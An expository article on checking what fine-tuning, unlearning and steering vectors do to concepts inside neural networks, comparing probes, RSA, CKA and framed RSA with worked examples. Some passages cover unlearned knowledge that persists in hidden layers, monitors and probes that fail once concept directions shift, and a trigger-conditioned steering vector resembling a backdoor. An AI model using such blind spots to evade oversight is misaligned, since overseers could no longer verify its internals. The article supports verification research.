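# Verifying internal concepts in neural networks after fine-tuning or unlearning

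## What is compared before and after a change to a network

A neural network turns an input into an output through a sequence of layers, each made up of many units. For a given input, each unit takes a numerical value called its activation, and the list of these values across a layer is that layer's *activation pattern* for the input. A layer of a large language model has thousands of units, so the pattern is a vector with thousands of entries. Researchers search these vectors for concepts such as a language, a sentiment, a fact about a person, or a hazardous subject. Roughly, a layer represents a concept if inputs that involve the concept produce systematically different patterns from inputs that do not.

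Developers usually change a network after its initial training. *Fine-tuning* continues the training on a smaller, more specific body of data, which changes the network's weights. *Unlearning* is meant to remove particular knowledge while keeping the rest. *Steering* adds a fixed vector to the activations as the network runs, without changing the weights. Any of these can alter the network's outputs, but the outputs alone do not show what happened to a concept inside the network.

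Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, measured how much a network's output and its internal representations can diverge after fine-tuning. They trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on sequences from an artificial grammar in which each hidden symbol has several interchangeable expansions. Then they fine-tuned the networks on sequences that omitted some of those expansions, half of them in the main experiment. The networks soon almost stopped generating the omitted expansions. But when an omitted expansion appeared in the context, it still produced nearly the same activations as a retained synonym, and the networks still used it to predict what came next. Both effects decayed only after orders of magnitude more training steps. A transformer that had learned two languages and was then fine-tuned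 on one of them showed a similar gap.

### The paired design

The basic experiment is to run the same inputs through the original and the modified network and record the activations at the same layer of each. This gives two tables, $X$ for the original and $Y$ for the modified network, with one row per input and one column per unit. Corresponding rows of $X$ and $Y$ belong to the same input, so a difference between them comes from the change to the network.

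Keeping the input the same takes some care. *Analysis of Quantized and Efficiently Adapted Protein Language Models* (2026) compares two ways of fine-tuning networks that read protein sequences. It keeps the sequences, their division into tokens and the attention masks identical within each pair, and leaves out the padding that fills short sequences up to a common length. A language model produces one vector per token, so the researcher also has to choose one pattern per input, such as the vector at the last token or the average over all tokens, and use the same choice before and after the change.

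Similarity scores depend largely on how the samples are paired. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), a study of networks that control robots, compares two layers of one network on paired samples and finds a similarity of 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. Shuffling one layer's samples breaks the pairing and lowers the score to 0.02.

### Readable, moved, used

A paired experiment can test whether the concept can still be read from the activations, whether the activations have changed, and whether the network still uses the concept to produce its output. An answer to one of these questions is easily mistaken for an answer to another.

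The usual instrument for reading a concept is a *probe*, a simple classifier that a researcher trains on activation patterns while the network's own weights stay fixed. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) gives the common linear form:

$$f_c(h) = \sigma(w_c^{\top} h + b_c)$$

Here $h$ is the activation pattern, the logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $w_c$ and $b_c$ are learned for concept $c$. The vector $w_c$ gives a *concept direction*. The further a pattern lies along it, the higher the probability the probe assigns to the concept. The number $b_c$ sets the threshold, so the probe's output depends on where the patterns lie as well as on how they are arranged.

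A successful probe shows only that the information is recoverable. A powerful probe can compute a relation itself from information in the layer, even if the layer does not represent that relation. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025) uses linear probes because their simplicity makes this less likely, though it does not rule it out. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021), which studies an early language model, uses two-layer networks as probes, so its accuracies also reflect information that no single direction carries. *ChaosProbe* (2026) lists cautions that apply to both kinds of probe: the capacity of the probe, the choice of control tasks (typically the same inputs with arbitrary labels, which a probe can fit only by memorising) and the gap between what a layer encodes and what the network uses.

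That gap matters a good deal for unlearning. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) trains a small decoder at each layer of unlearned models on part of the material the models should have lost, then tests it on a held-out part. It concludes that current methods mostly make the model's output stage insensitive to knowledge that the hidden layers still carry. The decoder's score is most informative when compared with the same decoder's score on a network that never saw the material, since some answers can be guessed from the form of the question.

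To find out whether a network uses something it represents, a researcher has to change that representation and observe the output. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, combined this kind of test with a before-and-after comparison in four language models, on three kinds of task. They estimated how much each connection between components contributed to performance, then checked the estimate by replacing the contributions of the top-ranked connections with those from a corrupted input. This hurt performance far more than doing the same to an equal number of random connections. The important components clustered in particular layers, but these were mostly not the layers that fine-tuning had changed most, so the amount a layer's activations change is a poor guide to how much the task depends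 on that layer.

### Three patterns and the distances between them

Whether activations have moved sounds like the simplest of the three questions, but the answer depends on what counts as a move. A layer with two units and three inputs is enough to show this. Let the patterns be

A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1), C = (1, 1).

The *Euclidean distance* between two patterns is the straight-line distance. Its square is the sum of the squared differences in each unit, which is 2 between A and B, and 1 between C and either of them. The distance depends only on where the patterns lie relative to one another.

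The *cosine distance* is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two patterns, measured from the origin, the point where all activations are zero. It depends on where the origin is but not on the lengths of the vectors. A and B are at right angles, so the distance between them is 1. C is at 45 degrees to each, so its distance from each is about 0.29.

The *correlation distance* is 1 minus the Pearson correlation between two patterns, taken across units. It ranges from 0 for perfectly correlated patterns to 2 for perfectly opposed ones. It equals the cosine distance between the patterns after each pattern's mean across units is subtracted from it. Subtracting the mean turns A into (½, −½) and B into (−½, ½), which point in opposite directions. C becomes (0, 0), which has no direction, so its correlation distance to any pattern is undefined.

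| Pair | Squared Euclidean | Cosine | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| A and C | 1 | 0.29 | undefined |
| B and C | 1 | 0.29 | undefined |

Real layers with thousands of units almost never produce a perfectly flat pattern like C, but the example shows that the correlation distance is unaffected by differences in overall activation level. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) describes this as convenient for brain research, where other analyses already cover the overall level of activity in a region.

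The term "mean activation" can refer to two quantities. The *unit mean* is the average over all units for one input, which is ½ for A, ½ for B and 1 for C. The correlation distance removes this average, which neuroscientists call the regional mean. The *centroid* is the average activation pattern over a set of inputs. It is a vector with one entry per unit, here (⅔, ⅔), and marks the location of the whole set. In the table $X$, a unit mean is the average of a row, and the centroid consists of the column averages.

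Papers often don't specify which kind of average they compare. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* feeds identical images to two versions of a robot-control network and reports the cosine similarity of "mean activations" for each layer. These must be mean vectors rather than means of individual units, because cosine similarity measures the angle between vectors. The similarity drops only in the last third of the layers, and the study infers that the earlier layers are intact. That inference is reasonable for average activations, but two sets of activation patterns can have the same mean and still be arranged quite differently around it.

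### Representational similarity analysis

Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, proposed a way to compare arrangements. They wanted to test computer models of vision against brain recordings, but nobody could say which unit of a model corresponded to which measured point in the cortex, so they compared distances instead of activations. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) has three steps.

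1. Record the activation pattern of every input in each of the two systems.
2. Within each system, compute the distance between every pair of patterns. The resulting table is the *representational dissimilarity matrix* (RDM). It is symmetric with zeros on the diagonal, so $n$ inputs give $n(n-1)/2$ distinct distances: three for A, B and C, and 4,950 for a hundred inputs.
3. Score how alike the two RDMs are with a *comparator*, usually a correlation between the two lists of distances.

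With $D_X$ and $D_Y$ for the two RDMs and $\rho$ for the comparator, the score is

$$\mathrm{RSA}(X, Y) = \rho\big(\mathrm{vec}(D_X),\ \mathrm{vec}(D_Y)\big)$$

where vec lists the entries above the diagonal. A Pearson correlation asks whether the two lists are related by a straight line. A Spearman correlation looks only at ranks, so that, as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) puts the idea, two representations count as similar when they order the pairs of inputs alike.

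The RDM summarises the *representational geometry* and contains more information than a probe's result. Kriegeskorte and Kievit point out that many different geometries allow a classifier to separate the same two classes. Schütt and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, describe a linear decoder as a single projection of the geometry, whereas the full matrix of distances, suitably adjusted for noise, captures the information available to every linear decoder.

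RSA was applied to language models as early as 2020, when *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* compared BERT with fine-tuned copies of itself on the same Wikipedia texts, layer by layer, with a Pearson comparator. The copies tuned for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another differed from the original mainly in the top layers, while a copy tuned on sentence structure began to diverge around layer 5. According to *Context Is King* (2026), RSA is still uncommon in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks. That paper subtracts the centroid from every pattern before computing cosine distances. In the three-pattern example, this changes the cosine distance between A and B from 1 to 1.8, and the other two distances from 0.29 to about 1.32. Two papers can therefore both report RSA with cosine distance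 even though the location of the patterns affects the results in only one of them.

### Centred kernel alignment

Machine-learning researchers more often use *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing neural networks. The linear version begins with a centring step: from each column of $X$ and of $Y$, subtract that column's mean. Each unit then averages zero over the inputs, which amounts to moving the centroid of each set to the origin. With the centred tables,

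$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top} X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top} X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^{\top} Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared products between every unit of one network and every unit of the other, and the denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1.

Kornblith and colleagues show that the formula's numerator, although it appears to compare units, equals the sum of the products of corresponding entries in two tables of similarities among *inputs*, $XX^{\top}$ and $YY^{\top}$. CKA is therefore closely related to RSA, but uses inner products instead of distances. Rotating, reflecting or uniformly enlarging either set of patterns does not change its value. Kornblith and colleagues chose not to make CKA ignore every invertible linear transformation, because a measure that did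 so would give the same score to any two layers with at least as many units as there are inputs, provided the patterns are linearly independent, and would be useless for wide layers.

These methods can give different scores for the same change. Suppose a change to the network doubles the activation of the first unit, so that the patterns become (2, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1). The squared distances go from 2, 1, 1 to 5, 1, 4. RSA on squared distances then gives 0.69 with a Pearson comparator and 0.87 with a Spearman comparator, and linear CKA gives 0.91. Scores also differ between versions of CKA. Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024), in *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, found 12 distinct variants in five code packages, and their scores for the same pair of datasets varied widely. A CKA of 0.9 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the variant and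 having a score to compare it with, such as the score between two fine-tuning runs that differ only in their random seed.

### When activations can be subtracted directly

RSA and CKA are most useful when the units of two networks don't correspond. Two networks trained separately from different random starting points may learn much the same thing, but unit 40 in one has no particular relation to unit 40 in the other, and subtracting their activations would produce noise. A fine-tuned network starts from the original's weights, with identical activations before the first training step, so its units still correspond to the original's. A researcher can therefore compute the displacement $y_i - x_i$ directly for each input $i$. The average of these displacements is exactly the difference between the two centroids, which centring would have removed.

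Shared coordinates also allow a stricter test of a concept direction, in which a probe trained on the original network is applied to the modified one without retraining. *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing* (2020) ran this test on BERT with probes that recognise a word's semantic class, and compared the results with those of new probes trained on the fine-tuned network. The original probes still worked well overall. Their performance fell most in the top layers, where a new probe could still recover the knowledge after its coordinates had shifted.

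A distance-based comparison can miss that kind of shift completely. Suppose the concept is present in A and C but absent in B, and the probe reads it from the first unit with a threshold of ½. Fine-tuning then swaps the two units, so A becomes (0, 1), B becomes (1, 0) and C stays at (1, 1). All the distances are unchanged, so RSA and CKA both equal 1. But the old probe now detects the concept in B and misses it in A, while a new probe on the second unit makes no mistakes. A good measure should ignore such a swap between separately trained networks, where the order of the units is arbitrary, but between a network and its fine-tuned copy the swap is a real change, and any steering vector or monitor built on the old direction would fail. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) therefore reports two numbers for each layer: the cosine similarity between the two patterns of each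 input, and the CKA of the whole set. If the first is low while the second stays near 1, the space has turned but kept its internal arrangement.

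## Networks trained by adding one vector per layer

Researchers usually compute a steering vector from activations, for example by subtracting the average activation on negative texts from the average on positive ones. They can also train the vector like a weight. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems to train one vector per layer. This raised accuracy about as much as training every weight in the network. Networks trained this way are unusually well suited to comparing activations before and after training, because only the vectors change.

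### Training the vectors

Each layer of a transformer adds its result to a running vector for every token, which researchers call the residual stream. Sinii and colleagues froze all the original weights and added one further vector $v_\ell$ at the end of each layer $\ell$:

$$h_{\ell,t} \leftarrow h_{\ell,t} + v_\ell$$

Every token position $t$ in every text receives the same vector. Such a constant term is called a *bias*, hence the paper's title. All the vectors start at zero, so the network is initially identical to the original. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, 32 layers of 4,096 units give 131,072 trainable numbers, about 0.0016% of the model's parameter count.

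The network writes several solutions to each training problem, and a program gives each solution a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if not. The update makes solutions with above-average rewards for that problem more probable. The researchers applied this method to seven base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families and tested them on six benchmarks: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023, MATH500, MinervaMath and OlympiadBench. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent.

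| Base model | Untrained | Vectors only | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.3 | 23.2 | 22.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2 | 36.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 26.1 | 42.3 | 41.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 18.1 | 33.9 | 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 24.8 | 43.3 | 43.5 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.7 | 26.1 | 26.1 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 3.9 | 9.1 | 11.5 |

The exception is the plain Llama3.1-8B, where the vectors recover only about 70% of the gain. "Matching" here also means matching the researchers' own full training run, which scores 77% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, against 75% for the vectors. Some other groups' fully trained versions of that model score between 78% and 88%. A score near zero, like that of the untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B, probably doesn't measure mathematical knowledge alone, because the checking program accepts an answer only in a prescribed format.

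Sinii and colleagues' working assumption is that a steering vector can only amplify features the network already has. If they are right, comparing activations before and after training should show that the original concepts are still there. Whether the comparison detects any change depends on the measure used.

### What each measure registers

If two inputs have activation patterns $x$ and $y$ just before a layer's vector $v$ is added, they have patterns $x+v$ and $y+v$ just after, so the vector shifts both by the same amount. If only one layer has a vector, the activations of the original and modified networks also differ by $v$ at that point. With a vector in every layer, this is true only at the first layer, because later layers receive activations that earlier vectors have already changed.

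Euclidean distance depends on the difference between two patterns, and the offset drops out of it:

$$(x+v)-(y+v) = x-y$$

Every entry of the RDM therefore stays the same, and RSA gives a perfect score with either a Pearson or a Spearman comparator.

Centred kernel alignment gives the same result for a slightly different reason. Adding $v$ to every row of $X$ raises the mean of each column by the corresponding entry of $v$, and the centring step subtracts it again. In matrix form, centring multiplies the table by $H = I - \frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of $n$ ones. Since $H\mathbf{1} = 0$,

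$$H(X + \mathbf{1}v^{\top}) = HX$$

and CKA equals exactly 1, however long the vector is. Kornblith and colleagues also define a nonlinear CKA, which replaces the inner products with a function of Euclidean distance. It too stays at 1.

Cosine distance does change, because the offset $v$ moves the patterns relative to the origin. The inner product of patterns $x$ and $y$ becomes $x^{\top}y + v^{\top}(x+y) + v^{\top}v$, and their lengths change too. As $v$ grows, all patterns point closer to the direction of $v$, so the cosine distances between them shrink towards zero.

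Correlation distance first subtracts the unit mean from each pattern. Writing $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{v}$ for the averages over units, the pattern $x+v$ turns into

$$(x - \bar{x}\mathbf{1}) + (v - \bar{v}\mathbf{1})$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ now has one entry per unit. The second bracket is zero only if $v$ has the same value in every unit. A trained vector with 4,096 entries will hardly ever come close to that. If its direction were random, the equal part would account for about 1/4,096 of its squared length on average, and the rest would affect the correlation distance.

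For example, adding the offset $v$ = (2, 0) to the three patterns A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (1, 1) moves them to (3, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 1). The squared Euclidean distances stay at 2 between A and B, 1 between A and C, and 1 between B and C, but the cosine of A and B rises from 0 to 0.894. The next table gives the distance between A and B under each measure and the effect of an offset that is equal in both units.

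| Offset | Squared Euclidean | Cosine | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 0.106 | 0 |
| (2, 2) | 2 | 0.077 | 2 |

The first offset makes two perfectly opposed patterns perfectly correlated. Only the second leaves the correlation distance unchanged. RSA can therefore detect steering when it uses cosine distance or, for any realistic vector, correlation distance, but not when it uses Euclidean distance. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) lists CKA as invariant to translation, meaning a shift of all patterns by the same vector, and RSA's invariances as dependent on the similarity function. *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (2023) likewise describes Euclidean distance as invariant to translation, and cosine similarity as invariant to uniform scaling instead.

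Even when the distance measure is sensitive to an offset, the RSA score can stay high. Under the offset (2, 0), the three cosine distances fall from 1, 0.29 and 0.29 to 0.11, 0.05 and 0.01, but RSA still gives 0.90 with a Pearson comparator and 0.87 with a Spearman comparator. Both comparators ignore a common change of scale, so shrinking all the distances lowers the score only to the extent that they shrink unevenly. The offset (2, 2) also shrinks the cosine distances, to 0.08, 0.02 and 0.02, but the pairs A–C and B–C remain tied, and the score is exactly 1. An offset is therefore easier to detect by checking the cosine distances themselves as well as the correlation between the two RDMs.

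Centring the activations before comparing them also removes the offset, which makes cosine distance as insensitive to it as Euclidean distance. *Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations on Riemannian and statistical manifolds* (2026) describes the classic methods as comparisons of two *centred* data matrices. Orthogonal Procrustes, another common measure, rotates or reflects one set of patterns to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the squared distance that remains. If the two sets differ only by an offset, that distance is zero after centring. Without centring, the offset (2, 0) moves the three patterns by a total squared distance of 12, and the best rotation reduces this only to about 10.1.

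Subtracting the original activations from the new ones gives the displacement $v$ for every input, so the difference between the two centroids is also $v$. A probe trained on the original network gives a less direct indication. Its input to the logistic function changes from $w_c^{\top}x + b_c$ to $w_c^{\top}x + b_c + w_c^{\top}v$, which is equivalent to moving the threshold. For example, the earlier probe uses a threshold of ½ on the first unit to detect a concept in A and C but not in B. After the offset (2, 0), the first unit has the values 3, 2 and 3, so the probe detects the concept in all three inputs. A new threshold of 2½ restores perfect accuracy. An offset of (0, 2) would not affect this probe, so a fixed probe can keep working even when the patterns have moved far. A later method adds a reference pattern, such as the origin, to the RDM so that the Euclidean distances also depend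 on location.

### A large effect from an offset in the last layer

Offsets that CKA and Euclidean RSA cannot register may still matter a good deal for the output. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, trained a vector in one layer at a time, in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. When the only vector sits in the last layer, all earlier layers process a given text exactly as in the original network, and the last layer's output differs by a pure offset. CKA is then 1 at every layer. In the Qwen model, however, average accuracy rises from 14.3% to 29.4%, about half of the way to the 43.8% that full training reaches. (The 14.3% is lower than the 24.8% in the first table because here the untrained network also samples its words at random instead of always choosing the most probable one.)

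Most of this gain comes from the first word of the answer. The vector makes answers more likely to start with "To", and appending "To" to each prompt raised the untrained network's accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. So the network already had much of the ability that the accuracy figures measure, and slightly changing how the answer starts was enough to bring it out. In the Llama model, the favoured first word is "Step", and a last-layer vector raises accuracy much less, from 11.7% to 14.7%.

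### How an offset spreads through later layers

Adding the same vector $v$ to every input of a layer can shift its outputs by different amounts, because layers are nonlinear. If a layer only multiplied its input by a matrix $W$, every output would shift by $Wv$, since $W(x+v) = Wx + Wv$. But a unit in the next layer might, for example, subtract the second activation from the first and replace negative results with zero. For A, B and C, this unit gives 1, 0 and 0 before the offset (2, 0) is added, and 3, 1 and 2 after. The outputs for A and C rise by 2, but the output for B rises by only 1, because the subtraction gave −1 before the offset and the unit had replaced that with zero.

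Normalisation has a similar effect. Before each main step, a transformer rescales every pattern according to its own size, so after rescaling, the same added vector changes a small pattern more than a large one. If the layer scales patterns to length 1, the offset (2, 0) leaves the normalised A at (1, 0) but moves the normalised B from (0, 1) to (0.89, 0.45). Attention, the step in which a token collects information from earlier tokens, adds further differences because the offset can change which tokens receive weight.

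The shared part of the shift doesn't vanish all at once, since each layer adds its result to the residual stream and leaves the old contents in place. If $f$ stands for everything the layer computes, its output is $x + f(x)$, and an offset in its input shifts the output by

$$v + \big[f(x+v) - f(x)\big]$$

The first term is the same for all inputs, but the bracketed term varies by input. Each further layer adds another input-dependent term.

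*Small Vectors, Big Effects* measures how far this process goes. The researchers insert a vector in layer $i$ and record how each token's activations at a later layer $\ell$ shift relative to the original network. They average these shifts over the dataset and compute the cosine between each token's shift and this average. The mean of these cosines, which they call Diff-Diff CosSim, is 1 for a pure offset and falls as the shifts vary more in direction.

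In the Qwen model, the agreement is at least 0.8 one layer after the insertion, whichever layer the vector is added to. For a vector inserted in the first layer, it falls to 0.54 eight layers later and to 0.31 near the end, then rises to 0.57 in the final layer. In the Llama model it falls faster, to 0.24 in the eleventh layer after the insertion, but recovers to between 0.4 and 0.6 in the second half of the network. Two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions have a cosine close to 0, so the tokens still share a direction. But for a token with a cosine of 0.31, only about a tenth of the squared length of its shift lies along the average, so most of the shift is by then specific to that token.

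CKA can therefore be 1 at the layer where the vector is added and lower at later layers. Centring removes the average shift, but the remaining differences between the shifts alter the distances between patterns. The size of the drop depends on how large these differences are relative to the original spread of the patterns, which a cosine cannot measure because it ignores length. A researcher who finds a high CKA at one layer of a steered network should also check several later layers and compare the centroids at each.

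Some layers transmit an added vector poorly. Vectors in layers 23 and 24 of the Qwen model, counting from zero, brought accuracy to only about 21%, while those in the neighbouring layers 22 and 25 reached 35.5% and 38.2%. The researchers traced the loss to the normalisation at the start of layer 25. A vector trained just after that step recovered most of the missing accuracy.

An early vector does not turn into the vector that training would find at a later layer. The researchers compared the shift that early vectors produce at each later layer with the vector trained there, and the cosine similarity soon fell towards zero. In the Qwen model, it dropped from 0.31 after one layer to 0.02 about twenty layers later. Because different directions can have the same effect, the researchers also trained two vectors in the middle of the network that were constrained to be at right angles to the original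 ones, but neither performed as well as the originals.

By the final layer, though, the average shifts are similar again. In the Qwen model, vectors added at any layer before the last produce average final-layer shifts with pairwise cosines of at least 0.75. The cosine between these shifts and the last-layer vector is only around 0.21. The location of the final activations is therefore a fairly consistent sign that a vector of this kind has been added, but it is little help in identifying the layer where it was added.

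### Adapters that act as steering vectors

Most fine-tuning does not restrict itself to constant vectors. A common economical method is *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix and adds to it the product $BA$ of two much narrower trainable matrices. Such an *adapter* contributes a vector to the layer's output that depends on the token. Sinii and colleagues write the two cases side by side:

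$$h' = h + s \qquad\text{and}\qquad h' = h + BA\,h_{\mathrm{MLP}}$$

where $s$ is a fixed steering vector and $h_{\mathrm{MLP}}$ is an intermediate activation pattern in the layer's feedforward block, or MLP, which processes each token separately. The additional freedom helped them on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. For three of four models, networks with fixed vectors stayed 5 to 7 points behind full training, and networks with adapters only 1 to 2½ points.

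An adapter does not have to use that freedom. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) examined cases in which a language model infers something from its fine-tuning data that is never stated there. In one task, the model sees the distances between other cities and an unnamed "City 12345", and must later name the city. In another, it sees inputs and outputs of a function with a meaningless name and must describe the function. In a third, it learns to choose either the risky or the safe option in a series of dilemmas, and must then report its own attitude to risk.

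The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B with an adapter in a single layer. On the tasks without a hidden trigger, this adapter generalised at least as well as adapters in all layers. The researchers then recorded the vector it added at 40 token positions, 20 in a training example and 20 in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Almost all pairs of these vectors had a cosine with an absolute value close to 1, so the adapter was adding more or less the same direction throughout both texts.

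This is close to a steering vector but not quite a constant offset. The absolute value of a cosine doesn't depend on length or sign, so the adapter may add the direction $v$ in different amounts $a_x$ and $a_y$ to two inputs. The difference between the two patterns then becomes $x - y + (a_x - a_y)v$, and Euclidean distances and CKA can both change. To test how much the common direction accounts for, Wang and colleagues averaged it over tokens, gave it a fixed length and added it to the original model in place of the adapter. On the function task, this worked about as well as the adapter in early layers, though with more variation and weaker generalisation overall. Vectors they trained from scratch matched or outperformed the adapters on every task without a hidden trigger.

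Even these trained vectors are not pure offsets in the residual stream. Gemma normalises the MLP's output before adding it to the stream, and the researchers added their vector before that normalisation. They also added it only at certain tokens: the codename for cities and functions, and the last token before the answer for attitudes to risk. So whether a comparison of activations finds an offset depends on the token and the point in the layer where the activations are taken.

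A constant vector can even produce conditional behaviour. In a fourth task, the model had to choose the risky option only when a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt. The researchers added the same vector to the last token whether or not the trigger was there, and the model chose correctly almost every time on new examples of the same kind. They tentatively suggest that the vector changes what the last token attends to, so it picks up information from the trigger when there is one. The effect disappeared when they restored the original attention queries, the vectors that determine what a token attends to. A uniform shift at one layer is therefore no evidence that all inputs will be affected alike.

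The direction of a trained vector is also hard to interpret. In the function task, an obvious candidate for this direction is the average activation for a real description, such as "divide by four", minus the activation for the meaningless name. Steering with this difference works well in early layers, but its cosine with the trained vector is very low, no higher than that of the vectors for other functions. Five training runs with different random seeds also produced vectors with low cosines to one another. A researcher who looked only for the expected concept direction in the displacement would therefore miss that the model had learned what the name stands for. Similarly, a low cosine between the displacements of two fine-tuned networks is weak evidence that they learned different things, unless it is well below the cosine between two runs of the same training.

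## Framed RSA: adding reference patterns to the comparison

RSA with Euclidean distances can't detect a constant offset, because every pattern moves by the same amount. A simple remedy is to add reference patterns that don't move. *Framed RSA* (Taylor and Kriegeskorte, 2025) adds two: the origin $z$, which has zero activation in every unit, and a uniform pattern $c$, which has the same positive value in every unit. The researcher appends both to the table of activations as if they were responses to two more inputs, computes the RDM of the enlarged table, and compares it with another system's RDM as usual.

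Taylor and Kriegeskorte wanted a single comparison to cover both the distances between patterns and a region's average activity, which brain researchers usually analyse separately. They also note that two layers with the same geometry but different mean activations can affect later layers differently, because the units of artificial networks have thresholds. The unit in the previous section that replaced negative results with zero has such a threshold.

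### Distances to the origin and to a uniform pattern

For an activation pattern $x$, the squared distances to the two reference patterns are

$$\lVert x-z\rVert^2 = \lVert x\rVert^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lVert x-c\rVert^2 = \lVert x\rVert^2 + \lVert c\rVert^2 - 2x^{\top}c$$

The distance to the origin is therefore the length of the pattern. The distance to $c$ also depends on the product $x^{\top}c$. If the layer has $d$ units and every entry of $c$ equals $k$, this product is $k$ times the sum of all activations, or $kd\bar{x}$, where $\bar{x}$ is the unit mean. Rearranging gives

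$$\bar{x} = \frac{\lVert x-z\rVert^2 + \lVert c\rVert^2 - \lVert x-c\rVert^2}{2kd}$$

The term $\lVert c\rVert^2$ is the squared distance between the two reference patterns, so it is also in the RDM. The framed RDM thus contains the unit mean of every input.

In the running example, let $c$ = (1, 1). The table shows the squared distances of A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (1, 1) to both reference patterns, before and after the offset $v$ = (2, 0).

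| Pattern | To origin: before | after | To c: before | after | Unit mean: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 1 | 5 | ½ | 1½ |
| B | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | ½ | 1½ |
| C | 2 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

For A, the formula gives (1 + 2 − 1)/4 = ½ before the offset and (9 + 2 − 5)/4 = 1½ after it. The offset doesn't change the three distances among A, B and C, so ordinary RSA still gives a perfect score. Adding the origin lowers the score to 0.26 with a Pearson comparator, and adding both reference patterns lowers it to 0.11.

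The researcher chooses the value of $k$. Taylor and Kriegeskorte set it so that the length of $c$ equals the average length of the inputs' patterns. Comparing a network before and after a change requires using the same $c$ for both versions, because otherwise part of the difference comes from rescaling the reference pattern.

The method also restricts the choice of distance. Correlation distance to $z$ or $c$ is undefined because neither pattern varies across units, and cosine distance to the origin is also undefined. Correlation distance is a common choice, however. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, compares language models using correlation distance and a Spearman comparator. A study like this would have to switch to a Euclidean distance before adding these reference patterns.

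### Recognising brain regions and network layers

Taylor and Kriegeskorte tested whether the reference patterns make it easier to recognise the same stage of processing in different people. They used 14 visual regions in eight people from the Natural Scenes Dataset, which contains functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) recordings of people looking at photographs. For each region, they averaged the RDMs of seven people. They then checked whether a region's RDM in the eighth person was most similar to the average for the same region. Chance accuracy was 1 in 14. They repeated the test with different numbers of photographs.

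They compared ordinary RSA, RSA with the origin, RSA with both the origin and $c$, and a plain correlation between the regions' mean responses to each photograph, which uses no distances.

Brain recordings are noisy, and noise makes measured patterns appear further apart than they are. The three RSA conditions therefore used the *crossnobis distance*, which multiplies two independent measurements of the same difference:

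$$(x_1-y_1)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x_2-y_2)$$

The subscripts 1 and 2 stand for separate measurements, and $\Sigma$ describes how the noise varies and correlates across measurement channels. Because the noise in the two measurements is independent, its contribution averages to zero. The comparator was a *whitened correlation*, which accounts for the errors that distances share when they involve the same pattern. A network that always gives the same activations for the same input has no measurement noise, so a plain squared Euclidean distance is enough.

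Framed RSA identified the brain regions more accurately than ordinary RSA, and each of the two reference patterns contributed to the improvement. The gain was largest for regions that researchers define by their average response, such as those that respond most to faces or places. This is partly a result of the test's design, because framed RSA includes average responses in its comparison.

Framed RSA did better than the mean responses alone when there were few photographs, but worse when there were many. So with enough photographs, adding the distances among them to the mean responses made identification worse. One possible reason is that the number of these distances grows with the square of the number of photographs, while each reference pattern adds only one distance per photograph. Taylor and Kriegeskorte do not test this explanation.

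The second test used ten copies of AlexNet, an image-recognition network, trained from different random starting points. The task was to match layers instead of brain regions. To make it harder, the researchers added noise to the activations, with a variance either equal to the signal's or 15 times as large. Framed RSA outperformed ordinary RSA and the mean responses at both noise levels.

The size of these improvements is hard to judge because the paper, a short conference contribution, plots the accuracies without listing them, and a longer version does not seem to have appeared. Both tests also compare different stages of processing in different individuals. A method that is good at telling an early layer from a late one may still miss a small change in one layer of one network.

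### What the reference distances register in a modified network

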